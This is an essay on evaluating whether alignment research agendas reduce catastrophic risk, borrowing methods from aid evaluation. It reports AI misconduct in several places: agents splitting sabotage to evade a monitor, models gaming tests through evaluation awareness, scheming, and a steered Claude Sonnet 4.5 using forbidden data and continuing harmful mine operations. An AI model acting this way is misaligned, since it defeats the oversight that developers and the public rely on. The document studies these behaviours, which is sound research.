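# Evaluating whether an alignment research agenda reduces catastrophic risk

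## What is being evaluated, and why the result cannot be observed directly

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Many of the people who do or fund this research justify it by their belief that it makes a catastrophe less likely. For a funder or a government, evaluating an alignment research agenda means finding out whether it reduces that likelihood and, if so, roughly by how much. This is difficult because nobody can observe a catastrophe being averted.

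### Alignment, agendas and catastrophe

Researchers use the word "alignment" in several ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), treats it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The *Singapore Consensus*, which sets out shared research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), treats it as the activity of making or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the emphasis at present is mostly on behaviour. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a narrower sense, in which a system is aligned if it is "trying" to do what some person intends, even if it fails. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people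 often disagree about which object they want to align, as well as about the properties it should have. On one of the conceptions in that paper, an aligned system is one that reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so a great deal of ordinary product improvement would count as alignment research.

"Making AI systems behave as intended" is an adequate working definition of alignment, but it does not mention safety. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that a developer with bad intentions could use alignment to build a more dangerous system, and that an aligned system can still do harm in the setting where people use it. So evidence that an agenda improves alignment is not yet evidence that it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

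A research agenda is a set of projects that share a problem, an approach and a reason for expecting the approach to help. Arb Research catalogued dozens in its review of technical AI safety in 2025. Interpretability researchers break a trained model into components and work out what each one computes, hoping to predict what the model will do in untested situations. Other teams monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of deception or sabotage. Others write plain-language statements of values and rules, called "constitutions" or specifications, and train models to follow them.

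For most of these agendas, Arb Research also gives a theory of change, which explains how and why people expect the work to have its intended effect and what assumptions that requires. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so these are sketches, but they are still informative. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the written reasoning staying faithful to what the model is actually doing. "Iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models after their main training, occupies an estimated 500 or more full-time staff across the industry. Its theory of change is little more than a list of assumptions, one of which is that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. The theories for the three example agendas end with a model that people understand, supervise or steer better, and none gives a figure for the chance of catastrophe.

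"Catastrophe" also needs a threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars in damage, and a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill specifies that the harm must come from a single incident. Alignment researchers often mean something much larger, such as what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An evaluator has to choose one definition because the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe over a stated period without the research, depends on it. An accident that kills 60 people is presumably more likely than a permanent loss of control, and an agenda could greatly reduce the risk of such accidents without making loss of control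 any less likely.

### Output, outcome and impact

Evaluators of aid programmes use separate terms for a project's work and its effects. In INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for charities, activities lead to outputs, outputs start to bring about outcomes, and outcomes eventually contribute to impact. Outputs are what a project produces, outcomes are what other people do differently because of it, and impact is the final effect, which for an alignment research agenda is a change in catastrophic risk. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard reference for government aid agencies, also counts unintended and negative effects as impacts, so research that accidentally raises the risk has an impact too.

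In a hypothetical project, a university team builds a monitor that reads the chain of thought of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) and raises an alarm when an agent seems to be planning sabotage. The team publishes a paper, the code, and a test on which the monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage attempts. These are all outputs, including the 90% result. A year later, an AI developer installs the monitor on the agents that work on its own systems and tells its staff to halt any agent that sets off the alarm. This is an outcome, because the project has changed what someone outside it does. The impact, if any, is a lower chance of catastrophe, perhaps because the staff halt an agent that would otherwise have disabled the developer's safeguards.

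Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The paper may be excellent, but developers might not read it. A developer may install the monitor but leave its alarms unread, or its next model may write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else. The developer might even feel so reassured that it gives its agents access it would otherwise have withheld. The output and the outcome would then both look like successes even though the risk had increased.

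People count outputs because they are the easiest of the three to count, and this happens in aid too. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, describes a Dutch programme, "Dialogue and Dissent", that funded advocacy by charities. Most of the charities relied heavily on tallies in their reports, such as the number of laws changed or publications made. An official at the Dutch evaluation office told a meeting that he would have preferred to learn how the advocacy had worked and where it had run into trouble, because that would have helped him design the next phase. Judging an alignment agenda by its papers and citations produces the same sort of tally.

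### Why the usual test is unavailable

An evaluator who wants to go beyond tallies must measure the expected result and attribute it to the intervention, two problems that the Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* treats separately. A good experiment addresses both. It measures the result before and after the intervention, and it uses a comparison group to represent the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. What Works Growth's *Understanding impact evaluation* (2024) says that evaluators would ideally have access to a parallel world. In practice, they use a substitute, such as villages that did not get a clinic or patients who got a placebo.

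Neither half of the experiment is possible for alignment research. No lasting loss of control has occurred, so there is no rate of catastrophe to measure before or after the research. The impact is also a change in probability, which can be observed only through how often events happen. Attribution would require a control group, but a catastrophe on that scale would affect everyone at once, and the research is already circulating in published methods that any developer can read.

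The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK Government's guide to evaluation, lists circumstances that make experimental methods less feasible, including a distant relationship between the intervention and the outcome, a small expected effect, an effect that builds up gradually, and the lack of an equivalent comparison group. All four plausibly apply to an alignment agenda. The guide allows evaluators to skip the comparison group in very simple cases, such as when a project brings water to a village and people then spend less time fetching it. Evaluators can credit the project in that case because nothing else would have changed in the meantime, but in AI many other things are changing.

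Could one just wait and see? Suppose two people disagree about an agenda. The optimist thinks it has cut the annual risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The sceptic thinks it did nothing and the risk is still 1%. To keep things simple, assume the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.995 if the optimist is right and 0.99 if the sceptic is. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. For a single quiet year it is about 1.005, which is next to nothing. The ratios for successive years multiply, so n quiet years give (0.995/0.99)^n. A ratio of 20 would move somebody who started at even odds to about 95% confidence in the optimist, which is a reasonable thing to ask for. Setting the two equal and solving:

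(0.995/0.99)^n = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.995/0.99) ≈ 2.996 / 0.00504 ≈ 595 years

Ten quiet years give a ratio of 1.05, enough to move that person from 50% to about 51%. Thirty years get them to 54%.

Even if the optimist is right that the risk is 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through 595 years without a catastrophe is only about 5%, so the experiment would most likely end in catastrophe before it produced an answer. The catastrophe would not settle the argument either, because in any given year it is only twice as probable on the sceptic's view as on the optimist's. Higher risks take less time to tell apart, but distinguishing 5% a year from 10% still takes about 55 years, which is too long to help anyone deciding on a grant this spring.

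The calculation also assumes, generously, that both people know for certain that the risk without the research would be 1%, and that nothing else changes the risk for six centuries. In practice, new models, new laws and better security would all change it within a few years. Even a confirmed risk of 0.5% would not show whether the research or one of these other changes had reduced it. Policymakers face a broader version of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

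Halving a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would be an enormous achievement even if nobody could observe the effect. The arithmetic also means that a decade without catastrophe wouldn't show that the safety work is succeeding or prove that there was never much danger. The last link in the chain, from what developers do differently to the chance of catastrophe, therefore has to rest on argument.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) is one attempt to make researchers spell out that argument. It contains a questionnaire about how their work is meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The questionnaire asks which hazards the work affects directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and how it improves safety more than general capabilities. One set of answers is for Jiminy Cricket, a collection of text-based environments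 for testing how AI agents behave in moral scenarios. The answers list a direct reduction in hazards and indirect benefits such as a better safety culture, and they include the concession that one could argue the scenarios are not directly relevant to existential risk. These answers are candid and give critics something to dispute, but they describe intended effects without providing evidence that those effects occur.

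People can observe the earlier links. Researchers can test whether the invented monitor catches sabotage on new kinds of task. An auditor can check whether the developer runs it, and can use the developer's logs to see whether staff respond to the alarms. One problem with these observations is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, which found that Claude 4.6 showed high levels of such awareness in what it wrote. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This is a serious defect, but researchers can try to build a better test, whereas they cannot create a second world to compare with this one.

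### What aid and public health do instead

Evaluators in aid and public health faced a milder form of this difficulty decades ago. Their programmes often ran alongside many others, changed along the way, and aimed at results that were years away. According to Ton, the evaluator John Mayne introduced contribution analysis about 25 years ago, when statistical methods for isolating a programme's net effect had proved inappropriate for some of this work. In contribution analysis, a form of theory-based evaluation, the evaluator writes down how the programme should produce its effect, gathers evidence on each step, and tries to rule out other explanations for the result.

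The UK Government recommends theory-based evaluation where evaluators cannot construct a suitable counterfactual. TASO, which publishes guidance on evaluation in education, notes that the approach can work with a small number of cases or even a single one. This makes it attractive for evaluating alignment research, where there is only one world to study. Theory-based methods can support the claim that a programme contributed to a change, but they do not usually measure how much it contributed, which is a large part of what a funder of alignment research wants to know.

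Three methods from this tradition are useful for alignment. A logic model is a diagram or table that sets out activities, outputs, outcomes and impact in order. In contribution analysis, evaluators gather evidence step by step for and against the claim that an activity helped cause an observed result. In realist evaluation, they look for the process that produces the effect in a given setting, to learn what works, for whom and in what circumstances.

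Health workers can usually count the final outcomes of a health programme, such as child deaths. The arithmetic above applies to these outcomes too, but the samples it requires are feasible. If a programme halves a 1% annual death rate among children, the evaluator needs about 595 child-years without a death to reach the same likelihood ratio of 20, and 595 children supply those in a single year. In practice some of the children would die, and a proper trial would have to measure the death rate without the programme instead of assuming it. By the usual statistical standards, that takes about 4,700 children in each group, followed for a year, which is a large but feasible trial.

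Even without a comparison group, the health evaluator generally knows whether deaths fell and has to work out why. If the theory of change was wrong, the death count can eventually show it. Some aid programmes lack this check, and advocacy of the kind the Dutch were funding probably resembles alignment research more than vaccination does. But much of the confidence people place in theory-based methods comes from settings where someone could eventually count the outcomes. An alignment evaluator can use these methods with fair confidence for the links that end in a developer's changed practice. For the link from changed practice to a lower risk of catastrophe, the methods can help organise the argument, but there will be no later count of outcomes to check it against.

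## Choosing the claim to evaluate

People who defend an alignment agenda often say that it "makes AI safer". This claim is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the work, the harms, or the baseline for comparison. Two careful evaluators could interpret it differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same research. The evaluator therefore needs to choose one specific claim first, and the best guide is the decision the evaluation will inform.

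### Starting from the decision

If forty teams already work on sabotage monitors like the hypothetical one described earlier, a foundation with one grant to give needs to know what the forty-first project would add. Even if the agenda as a whole has been very valuable, the next project may add almost nothing, because the earlier teams have solved the easier problems. A researcher considering joining a team has the narrower question of what would change if she took the job instead of the next applicant. A developer deciding whether to adopt the monitor needs to know whether it works on the developer's own agents, regardless of who deserves the credit. If the foundation is considering ending its support, it should count only future work, since developers can keep using the published papers and code after the money ends.

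All of these decisions concern an agenda's future effects, which the evaluator has to forecast mostly from evidence about the past. She can check whether developers installed the last monitor, for example, but she can only forecast what will happen to the next one. A good record helps with the forecast, but less so if developers have since hired their own staff to do the same work. The evaluator should write down whether she is claiming that the agenda has helped or that more of it will help, because it is easy to start with the first claim and end up defending the second.

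The evaluator also has to say which harms count. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) observes that many researchers would agree that AI safety covers any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, yet they often talk as if it meant only catastrophic risks from future systems. The paper argues for the broad meaning, partly because it encourages people to judge each effort on its merits. This definition sorts research by its aim, so a project can count as safety research without making anyone safer. An evaluator who accepts the broad meaning still has to distinguish between harms, since a monitor that stops leaks of customers' private data may do nothing about loss of control.

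The period a claim covers matters because methods go out of date. The monitor works only while models write out their reasoning in a form people can read. If developers stop building models that do this in three years, the same claim could be true for the next three years but mostly false for the next twenty.

The baseline is the hardest of these choices. "Without the research" could mean a world with no monitoring research, one where this team never formed but the others carried on, or one where the foundation spent the money on something else. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) shows that what counts as the cause depends on the comparison. If someone asking what caused a man's skin cancer is comparing him with himself before he fell ill, a dose of radiation could be the answer. If they are comparing him with other men who received the same dose, radiation can't be the answer, and the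 cause is more likely to be something in his constitution. Similarly, the monitor may look like a large improvement over having no monitor but a small one over what the developer's own engineers would have built by the summer.

### Four accounts of causation

The question "did the research cause the improvement?" can still mean several things. In *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, Nielsen and Lemire (2026) find four accounts of causation in John Mayne's work on contribution analysis: counterfactual, configurational, generative and probabilistic. These accounts lead to different answers in the following invented case.

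Coding agents have been getting past the monitor by splitting a sabotage plan across several files. Teams in Toronto and Zurich independently find the same fix and publish it in the same week. A developer's engineers draw on both papers to install the fix, though either paper alone would have been enough.

On the *counterfactual* account, the evaluator asks whether the result would have happened anyway. Without the Toronto team's paper, the engineers would have used the Zurich team's, and vice versa, so neither team made a difference individually. Together they did, because the gap would have stayed open if neither paper had existed. An evaluator who scored the teams separately and added the scores would therefore get zero for work that closed the gap.

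On the *configurational* account, she asks which combinations of conditions produce the result. Mackie's example is a house fire that investigators blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler in the right place. These three conditions were sufficient together, but the other two would not have started the fire without the short-circuit. Mackie calls this kind of cause an INUS condition: an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a condition that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient for the result.

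In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y,

P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y,

and neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. Where a monitor stops an act of sabotage, A is the monitor. X includes staff who read its alarms and have the authority to halt the agent. Y covers everything else that could have stopped the sabotage, such as strict limits on which files the agent can change. Nobody has to list all of X and Y to make a claim of this kind, which is just as well, since nobody could.

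Combinations like this can also lead people to claim too much credit. Befani (2012), in *Models of Causality and Causal Inference*, imagines pupils who do well only if they have books, good teachers, incentives to study and regular attendance. Because performance falls from high to low if any one of the four is missing, testing them one at a time would credit each with the whole improvement. Four charities that each supplied one of them could all report the same gain. A funder of alignment research could make this mistake by paying for a monitor, staff training and an emergency procedure, then adding up three reports of the same reduction in risk.

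Each of the two papers is an INUS condition of the fix, since each was enough in combination with engineers who were willing to act. This does not settle whether both papers caused it. Mackie thinks that when people say A caused a particular event, they often imply that no sufficient combination without A was present at the time. That does not hold for either paper, because the other paper and the willing engineers were also a sufficient combination. Mackie compares such cases to two bullets that pass through a man's heart simultaneously. People ordinarily hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and Mackie leaves them free to decide how to use the word "cause".

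McDonnell suggests in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* that the hesitation may come from confusing two ideas. Each member of a firing squad of eight makes a contribution, as the eight bullet holes show, but none of them individually makes the difference between the prisoner living and dying. Toronto and Zurich are in the same position. McDonnell stays neutral about which idea philosophers should analyse. For an evaluator, the problem is that even a tiny effect can count as a contribution. In another of McDonnell's examples, a dog barking in the distance minutely changes how a window breaks when a rock hits it, so the bark contributes too. Anyone who reports that a project "contributed" should therefore say whether its contribution was closer to that of a bullet or that of the bark.

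On the *generative* account, the evaluator traces the process that led to the result. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) points out that a counterfactual comparison can establish that a cause had an effect without revealing what happened in between. In the two-team case, tracing the process means reading the engineers' messages and code history. Suppose these records show that the story above was wrong, and that the engineers installed Toronto's version on Monday and opened Zurich's paper on Thursday out of curiosity. Then only Toronto's work produced the fix. The counterfactual answer has hardly changed, because without Toronto the gap would have stayed open for about three more days.

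On the *probabilistic* account, the evaluator asks whether the research raised the chance of the result. If two teams each had an independent 50% chance of finding the fix, the chance that at least one would find it was 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%, compared with 50% for one team alone. The second team therefore added 25 percentage points, even if in hindsight it made no difference. If both teams were following the same lead and were bound to succeed or fail together, the second team would have added nothing.

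Raising the chance of a result is not quite the same as causing it, and *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* (Glynn, 2011) notes well-known cases of each without the other. Zurich raised the chance of a fix even if nobody read its paper until Thursday. Conversely, a funder might replace a team with a 60% chance of success with one that has a 30% chance, and the weaker team might still succeed. Its work would then have caused the fix, even though choosing that team made a fix less likely.

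Evaluators also use probabilities to express their own confidence. Befani and Mayne describe their method as a shift from "assessing impact" to "assessing confidence" about impact. Impact and confidence are easy to confuse in a report. Someone can be 90% sure that a project helped and have no idea how much it helped.

An evaluator of alignment research will probably need more than one of these accounts. The INUS formula suits events that either happen or don't, such as a developer installing a fix. It fits badly when the result is a fall in the annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, which requires comparing probabilities.

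### The funder, the historian and the dispute over counterfactuals

A historian writing about how the developer closed the gap should include both teams. Leaving them out because neither made a difference would leave the fix unexplained. A funder deciding whether to pay for a third team needs to know what would happen without the money, which the history doesn't show.

Befani retells a similar disagreement between two historians over whether the assassination of the Archduke of Austria caused the First World War. The expert on assassinations says it did, because other assassinations have had terrible consequences. The expert on political instability says the instability was the real cause, because other unstable situations ended in war with or without an assassination. Befani thinks both are right, about different parts of the same combination of causes. A funder has to think more like the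 expert on instability, because the question is whether the result would have happened anyway. But the funder can also learn from how the result came about. If the engineers chose Toronto's version because it came with working code, that is useful to know before the next grant.

Evaluators have long disagreed about how far they can do without the counterfactual question. In his early papers, Mayne accepted that designs with a comparison group were better for establishing a causal claim. Nielsen and Lemire report that he grew more sceptical from about 2008, and by 2011 was arguing that in complex settings nobody can isolate a programme from its surroundings, even in theory. Mayne's brief *Making Causal Claims* redefines "making a difference" to mean that a programme was a necessary part of a package of causes that together were sufficient. Ton goes further and proposes that funders replace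 the term "impact evaluation" with "contribution analysis" when they commission studies. He argues that looking only for net effects wastes the chance to learn how a programme interacted with everything else going on around it.

The objection is that funders keep asking, with good reason, how much difference the programme made. Two agendas might both contribute to safety while one does a hundred times more, and a funder with a limited budget needs to know which. Mayne worked with Ton and others on ways to meet this demand, but in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors* (2019) he concludes that contribution analysis does not by itself estimate the relative importance of causes, let alone their size, and that there are probably no quantitative answers. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, a guide for practitioners, lists "to what extent, quantitatively" among the questions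 that the approach is not suitable for.

Mayne makes a strong argument against insisting on comparison groups, but a weaker one for dropping the question of what would have happened otherwise, which people can reason about without an experiment. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, uses the example of oxygen, matches and fires to show that counterfactuals can be derived from basic scientific knowledge. The developer's engineers could likewise say, with some confidence, what they would have installed if Toronto had never published. Such answers are only as reliable as the causal knowledge behind them, and little is known about what affects the chance of catastrophe.

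Mayne's new definition also keeps half of the counterfactual, because a project is a necessary part of a package only if the package would have failed without it. The definition doesn't cover whether another package would have achieved the same result, as happened with Toronto and Zurich. An evaluator working for a funder should ask this separately. A rough range, with reasons, is more useful than a confident statement that the project contributed.

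### Could the contribution be important?

It is worth checking whether the claim could be true before collecting much evidence. Mayne includes this check in the first of contribution analysis's six steps. In BetterEvaluation's version, the evaluator asks whether an important contribution is likely, given the size of the programme, the size and nature of the problem, and the other influences on the problem. If it isn't, there may be no point in completing the analysis.

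An evaluator can start by estimating only the most risk the monitor could remove. Suppose that sabotage by developers' own coding agents accounts for a tenth of the baseline risk, and that the monitor could reach the developers responsible for half of that tenth. Even a perfect monitor would then remove at most 5% of the risk, lowering a baseline of 1% a year to 0.95%. These fractions are invented, and people would argue about the real ones, but a team that promises to halve the risk would have to defend very different fractions. The evaluator can find this out in an afternoon, though a claim that passes this check has only been shown to be worth testing.

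Two parts of the check need adjusting for research. In aid, the size of a programme often limits its reach, since a budget that buys textbooks for ten schools will not raise results across a country. A published method is easy to copy, so three people can in principle affect every developer, and the size of a team is a poor guide to its reach. The number of other people already working in the area matters more. Hundreds of people already work on the routine adjustment of models, for example, so anyone proposing a small project there has to explain what it would add that those people would not have done themselves.

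The word "likely" is also too strict. A theoretical project might have a 5% chance of removing a large part of the risk, and a funder could reasonably pay for that. The check should rule out only projects that could not matter much even if they succeeded.

Evaluators can also choose a claim by asking where a contribution could plausibly appear. BetterEvaluation describes an evaluation of two research centres that hoped to promote sustainable forestry in six countries of the Congo Basin. Forestry researchers do not manage the forests, and international charities were working towards the same goal. The evaluators found the centres' most significant contributions in national management standards and in the certification criteria for timber companies. Alignment researchers similarly rarely control the systems they study, so their influence is most likely to appear first in what developers install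 or what a standard requires.

### Writing the claim down

Suppose the foundation is deciding whether to fund the Toronto team for another year, to work on sabotage that an agent spreads over several days. "This agenda makes AI safer" could become:

> If the foundation funds the Toronto team in 2027, at least one large developer will run a monitor that catches slow sabotage by its own coding agents, at least a year sooner than if the foundation spends the money elsewhere and other teams continue their work. The developer's staff will stop some sabotage they would otherwise have missed. This will lower the chance of a loss of control before 2035.

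People can now use evidence to dispute the claim. The evaluator can check the developer's records to see whether and when it installed such a monitor, and check logs to see whether staff act on the alarms. To judge "a year sooner", the evaluator can ask what the developer's engineers had already planned and how close other teams were to building one. The claim is weaker if no developer has installed the monitor by the end of 2029, or if one of them had a version half built before the grant began.

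The claim about loss of control has no comparable test. Supporting it requires an argument about how much of the risk comes from slow sabotage and how much of that risk the monitor would remove. Keeping this claim separate makes it harder to mistake good evidence about installation for evidence about catastrophe.

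## Writing the causal chain as a logic model

The claim about the Toronto team links a grant in 2027 to the chance of a loss of control before 2035 in only three sentences. For the grant to affect that chance, many people have to act, from the engineers who install the monitor to the manager who accepts the disruption of halting an agent halfway through a job. A logic model lists each step separately, so anyone who doubts the claim can point to the step they doubt.

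### The logframe

The best-known logic model is the logical framework, or logframe. Bakewell and Garbutt (2005), in *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach*, a review for the Swedish aid agency Sida, trace it from US military planning through NASA to USAID, the American aid agency. By the end of the 1990s many donors required one with every grant application. It is a table with four rows, one for each level of result, and four columns. A logframe for the Toronto monitor might look like this:

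| Intended result | Indicator | Source of evidence | Assumptions for reaching the next level up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact:** a lower chance of loss of control before 2035 | None that anyone could read in time | Argument about how much of the risk comes from slow sabotage | |
| **Outcome:** a large developer runs the monitor and its staff halt agents that set it off | Share of coding agents covered; share of alarms that staff act on | The developer's logs, checked by an auditor | Slow sabotage is a real route to loss of control, and nothing else would have stopped it |
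| **Output:** a monitor that catches slow sabotage | Share of planted attempts it catches, on tasks the team did not build | Tests by an outside group | Developers can afford to run it, models still write readable reasoning, and someone has the authority to halt an agent |
| **Activities:** the team builds and tests the monitor for a year | Tests completed | Grant reports | The team can get realistic agents to practise on |

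The relation between the rows is called the *vertical logic*. The reader starts at the bottom left and zigzags upwards. If the team does the work and can get realistic agents, it will have a monitor. If it has a monitor, developers can afford to run it, and the other assumptions in that row hold, a developer will use it.

Gasper (2000), in *Logical Frameworks*, points out that this is a claim about sufficient conditions, meaning that reaching one level is enough to produce the next if the assumptions hold. People often assume that each level is also necessary, which is frequently wrong. For example, limits on file access could also stop slow sabotage, so a failure in the output row would not rule out the impact.

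Teskey (2021) thinks the assumptions column is probably the most important one, and in *In praise of…. Logframes* he recommends writing it as a series of "because" statements. In his example, training staff will improve an organisation's performance *because* its managers have started to track performance, the public is pressing for better service, and the organisation has recently dismissed some poor performers. An evaluator can check each of those reasons, whereas "assuming that staff apply their new skills" only restates the hoped-for result.

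The two middle columns contain the *horizontal logic*, which sets out how anyone would know that a result had occurred. Bakewell and Garbutt cite an example from a Norwegian aid agency handbook that confuses an indicator with a target. The objective was higher agricultural production, and the "indicator" was that 500 smallholders would raise their rice yields by 50% in a year. That is a target, whereas the indicator is the change in yields, whatever its size. The distinction matters for the monitor because a team with a target of catching 90% of planted sabotage can meet it by planting easier sabotage.

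An indicator also has to respond to the project. Gasper describes a USAID manpower planning project in Jamaica that used the national unemployment rate as its indicator, though many stronger forces also affected that rate. He suggests comparing the people the project dealt with to similar people it did not. A count of AI incidents worldwide would be an equally poor indicator for the monitor's top row. One of Teskey's rules is that the goal must always have a measure, but an alignment evaluator can't follow it, for the reasons in the first section. Marking the cell "none" is better than filling it with a number that would change for reasons unrelated to the project.

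### Making the steps small enough

Four rows are often too few, and USAID staff called squeezing a long chain into them "jamming". Gasper thinks the part most often lost is the connection between what a project does and the grand aim in the top row. The German aid agency GTZ addressed the problem by adding a level for what people do with a project's goods or services, since a clinic only benefits people if they visit it. The table above is also jammed, because its outcome row contains both a decision to install the monitor and a habit of acting on its alarms, and different people are responsible for each.

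Mayne's solution is to nest theories of change, with an overview of the whole chain and a smaller theory for each group that has to change its behaviour. The monitor would need one for the engineers who install it, one for the staff who watch the alarms, and one for the managers who decide what those staff are allowed to do in response to an alarm. INTRAC's *Programmatic results frameworks* (2024) similarly recommends that people working on large programmes draw the links between outputs and outcomes before turning them into rows.

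Mayne also proposed criteria for a robust theory of change. People should be able to understand it and broadly agree with it. Its results should be clear enough to recognise, and they should follow one another in a plausible order and at a plausible speed. Each assumption should be necessary for its link and likely to hold, and the effort should be in proportion to the expected result. The Toronto table does badly on speed because it gives almost no dates. If the monitor takes a year to build and a developer takes eighteen months to install it, models may no longer write readable reasoning by the time it is in use.

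Brian Belcher and colleagues, who evaluate research programmes, divide the chain by how much control the researchers have over each part. The *sphere of control* contains the researchers' own activities and outputs. The *sphere of influence* contains the people they can inform, persuade or help but cannot command, such as a developer's engineers. The *sphere of interest* contains the effects they care about that depend mostly on others. An evaluator can hold the Toronto team responsible for its tests, expect it to show some effect on developers, and expect only a good argument that its work makes catastrophe less likely. The boundary between control and influence is blurry. Gasper notes that even aid projects rarely have complete control over their outputs, and in research an experiment done in good faith can fail.

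### Starting from both ends

People who start with a project tend to find a harm it happens to prevent. To guard against this, the evaluator should draw the chain twice.

The evaluator first draws the chain backward from the harm, leaving the project out. She asks what would have to be true just before the loss of control, then just before that, until she reaches something a researcher or developer could change. Next, she draws a chain forward from the project's output, asking who would use it and what they would then do that they would not otherwise have done, until she can no longer name a person or a decision. She then compares the two chains to find where they fail to meet. Often the forward chain ends with the project producing information, while the backward chain ends at somebody with the power to stop something.

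Outside reviewers used a similar method on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend that reviewers draw their own pathways to harm, compare them with the developer's, and work out how any differences affect the argument. They say this helps reviewers decide how much rigour to demand, find routes the developer missed, and list the systems whose failure could let harm through.

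Their own pathways fell into two classes. In the first, a model causes the harm directly. In the second, something weakens the developer's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. A misaligned model could weaken the safeguards, but so could staff who rely on AI so heavily that they stop understanding their own systems. An agenda that made scheming impossible would not prevent this overreliance, so it belongs on the evaluator's map even if the project does nothing about it.

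The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, though this is below the reviewers' own financial threshold of $1 billion for severe harm. The cases are good evidence that one harmful change can get past ordinary checks, but weaker evidence about a misaligned model, because nobody involved was trying to do damage or had anything to hide. Still, they mean that DeepMind has to show why stealth is needed, and Barrett and colleagues found that the evidence offered for that premise resembled an intuitive analogy.

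The review took six people about one day a week for three months. A funder could do a rougher version in a few days, as long as the person who traces the causal chain back from the harm has not yet read the grant proposal.

### A worked example: Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that it often recognised the tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to this awareness.

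Anthropic's interpretability researchers then looked inside the model for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's published account of its tests, reports that one feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" had grown more active over training when the model read *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The researchers used a technique called steering to weaken this and similar features while the model was running, then repeated their tests.

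In one scenario, the model was competing to build the most accurate content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature weakened it used the data and wrote that this broke the rules. In another scenario, it was running a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. It normally wrote that this looked like a test and declined to take part, but with the feature weakened it kept maximising production as reports of poisoned patients came in.

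This episode is usually summarised as measured misalignment having fallen to 0%, but being about 8% when the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The 8% figure doesn't establish the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the researchers had altered its internal activity and used scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Anthropic also reports that the model did not behave worse than its predecessors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, in any of these experiments, so some of the improvement since those models was probably real.

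How could this work reduce the risk of catastrophe? Working back from the harm, a model uses its access to disable safeguards. Before that, the developer gave it the access, because it had passed the tests, because it could tell that they were tests. Working forward from the project, researchers find the features, weaken them, see more misbehaviour and publish the result. The two chains fail to meet between the published result and the decision about access. Five links would join them up:

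| Link | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| **L1.** The method reveals misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss | Steering weakens awareness without damaging the model in other ways, and the misbehaviour would also occur in real use |
| **L2.** Developers use it | They have access to the model's internals, skilled staff and time before release, and the method works on the next model |
| **L3.** Its findings change a training or release decision | The findings arrive before the decision, and whoever decides believes them and will accept a delay |
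| **L4.** The changed decision makes the system safer, not merely better at passing | The developer does not just train the model to look good under steering, and the improvement carries over to situations nobody tested |
| **L5.** No other safeguard would have prevented the harm | Monitoring, limits on access and other tests would all have failed |

L1 has the most public evidence. The two scenarios are single transcripts, and results vary from run to run, but Anthropic found the same tendency across its automated audits as a whole. It also looked for the effect without steering by running 100 honeypot prompts ten times each on an earlier version of the model. In runs where the model did not mention being tested, activity in these features only weakly predicted whether it would behave well. Awareness therefore accounts for some of the good behaviour, but probably not most of the variation.

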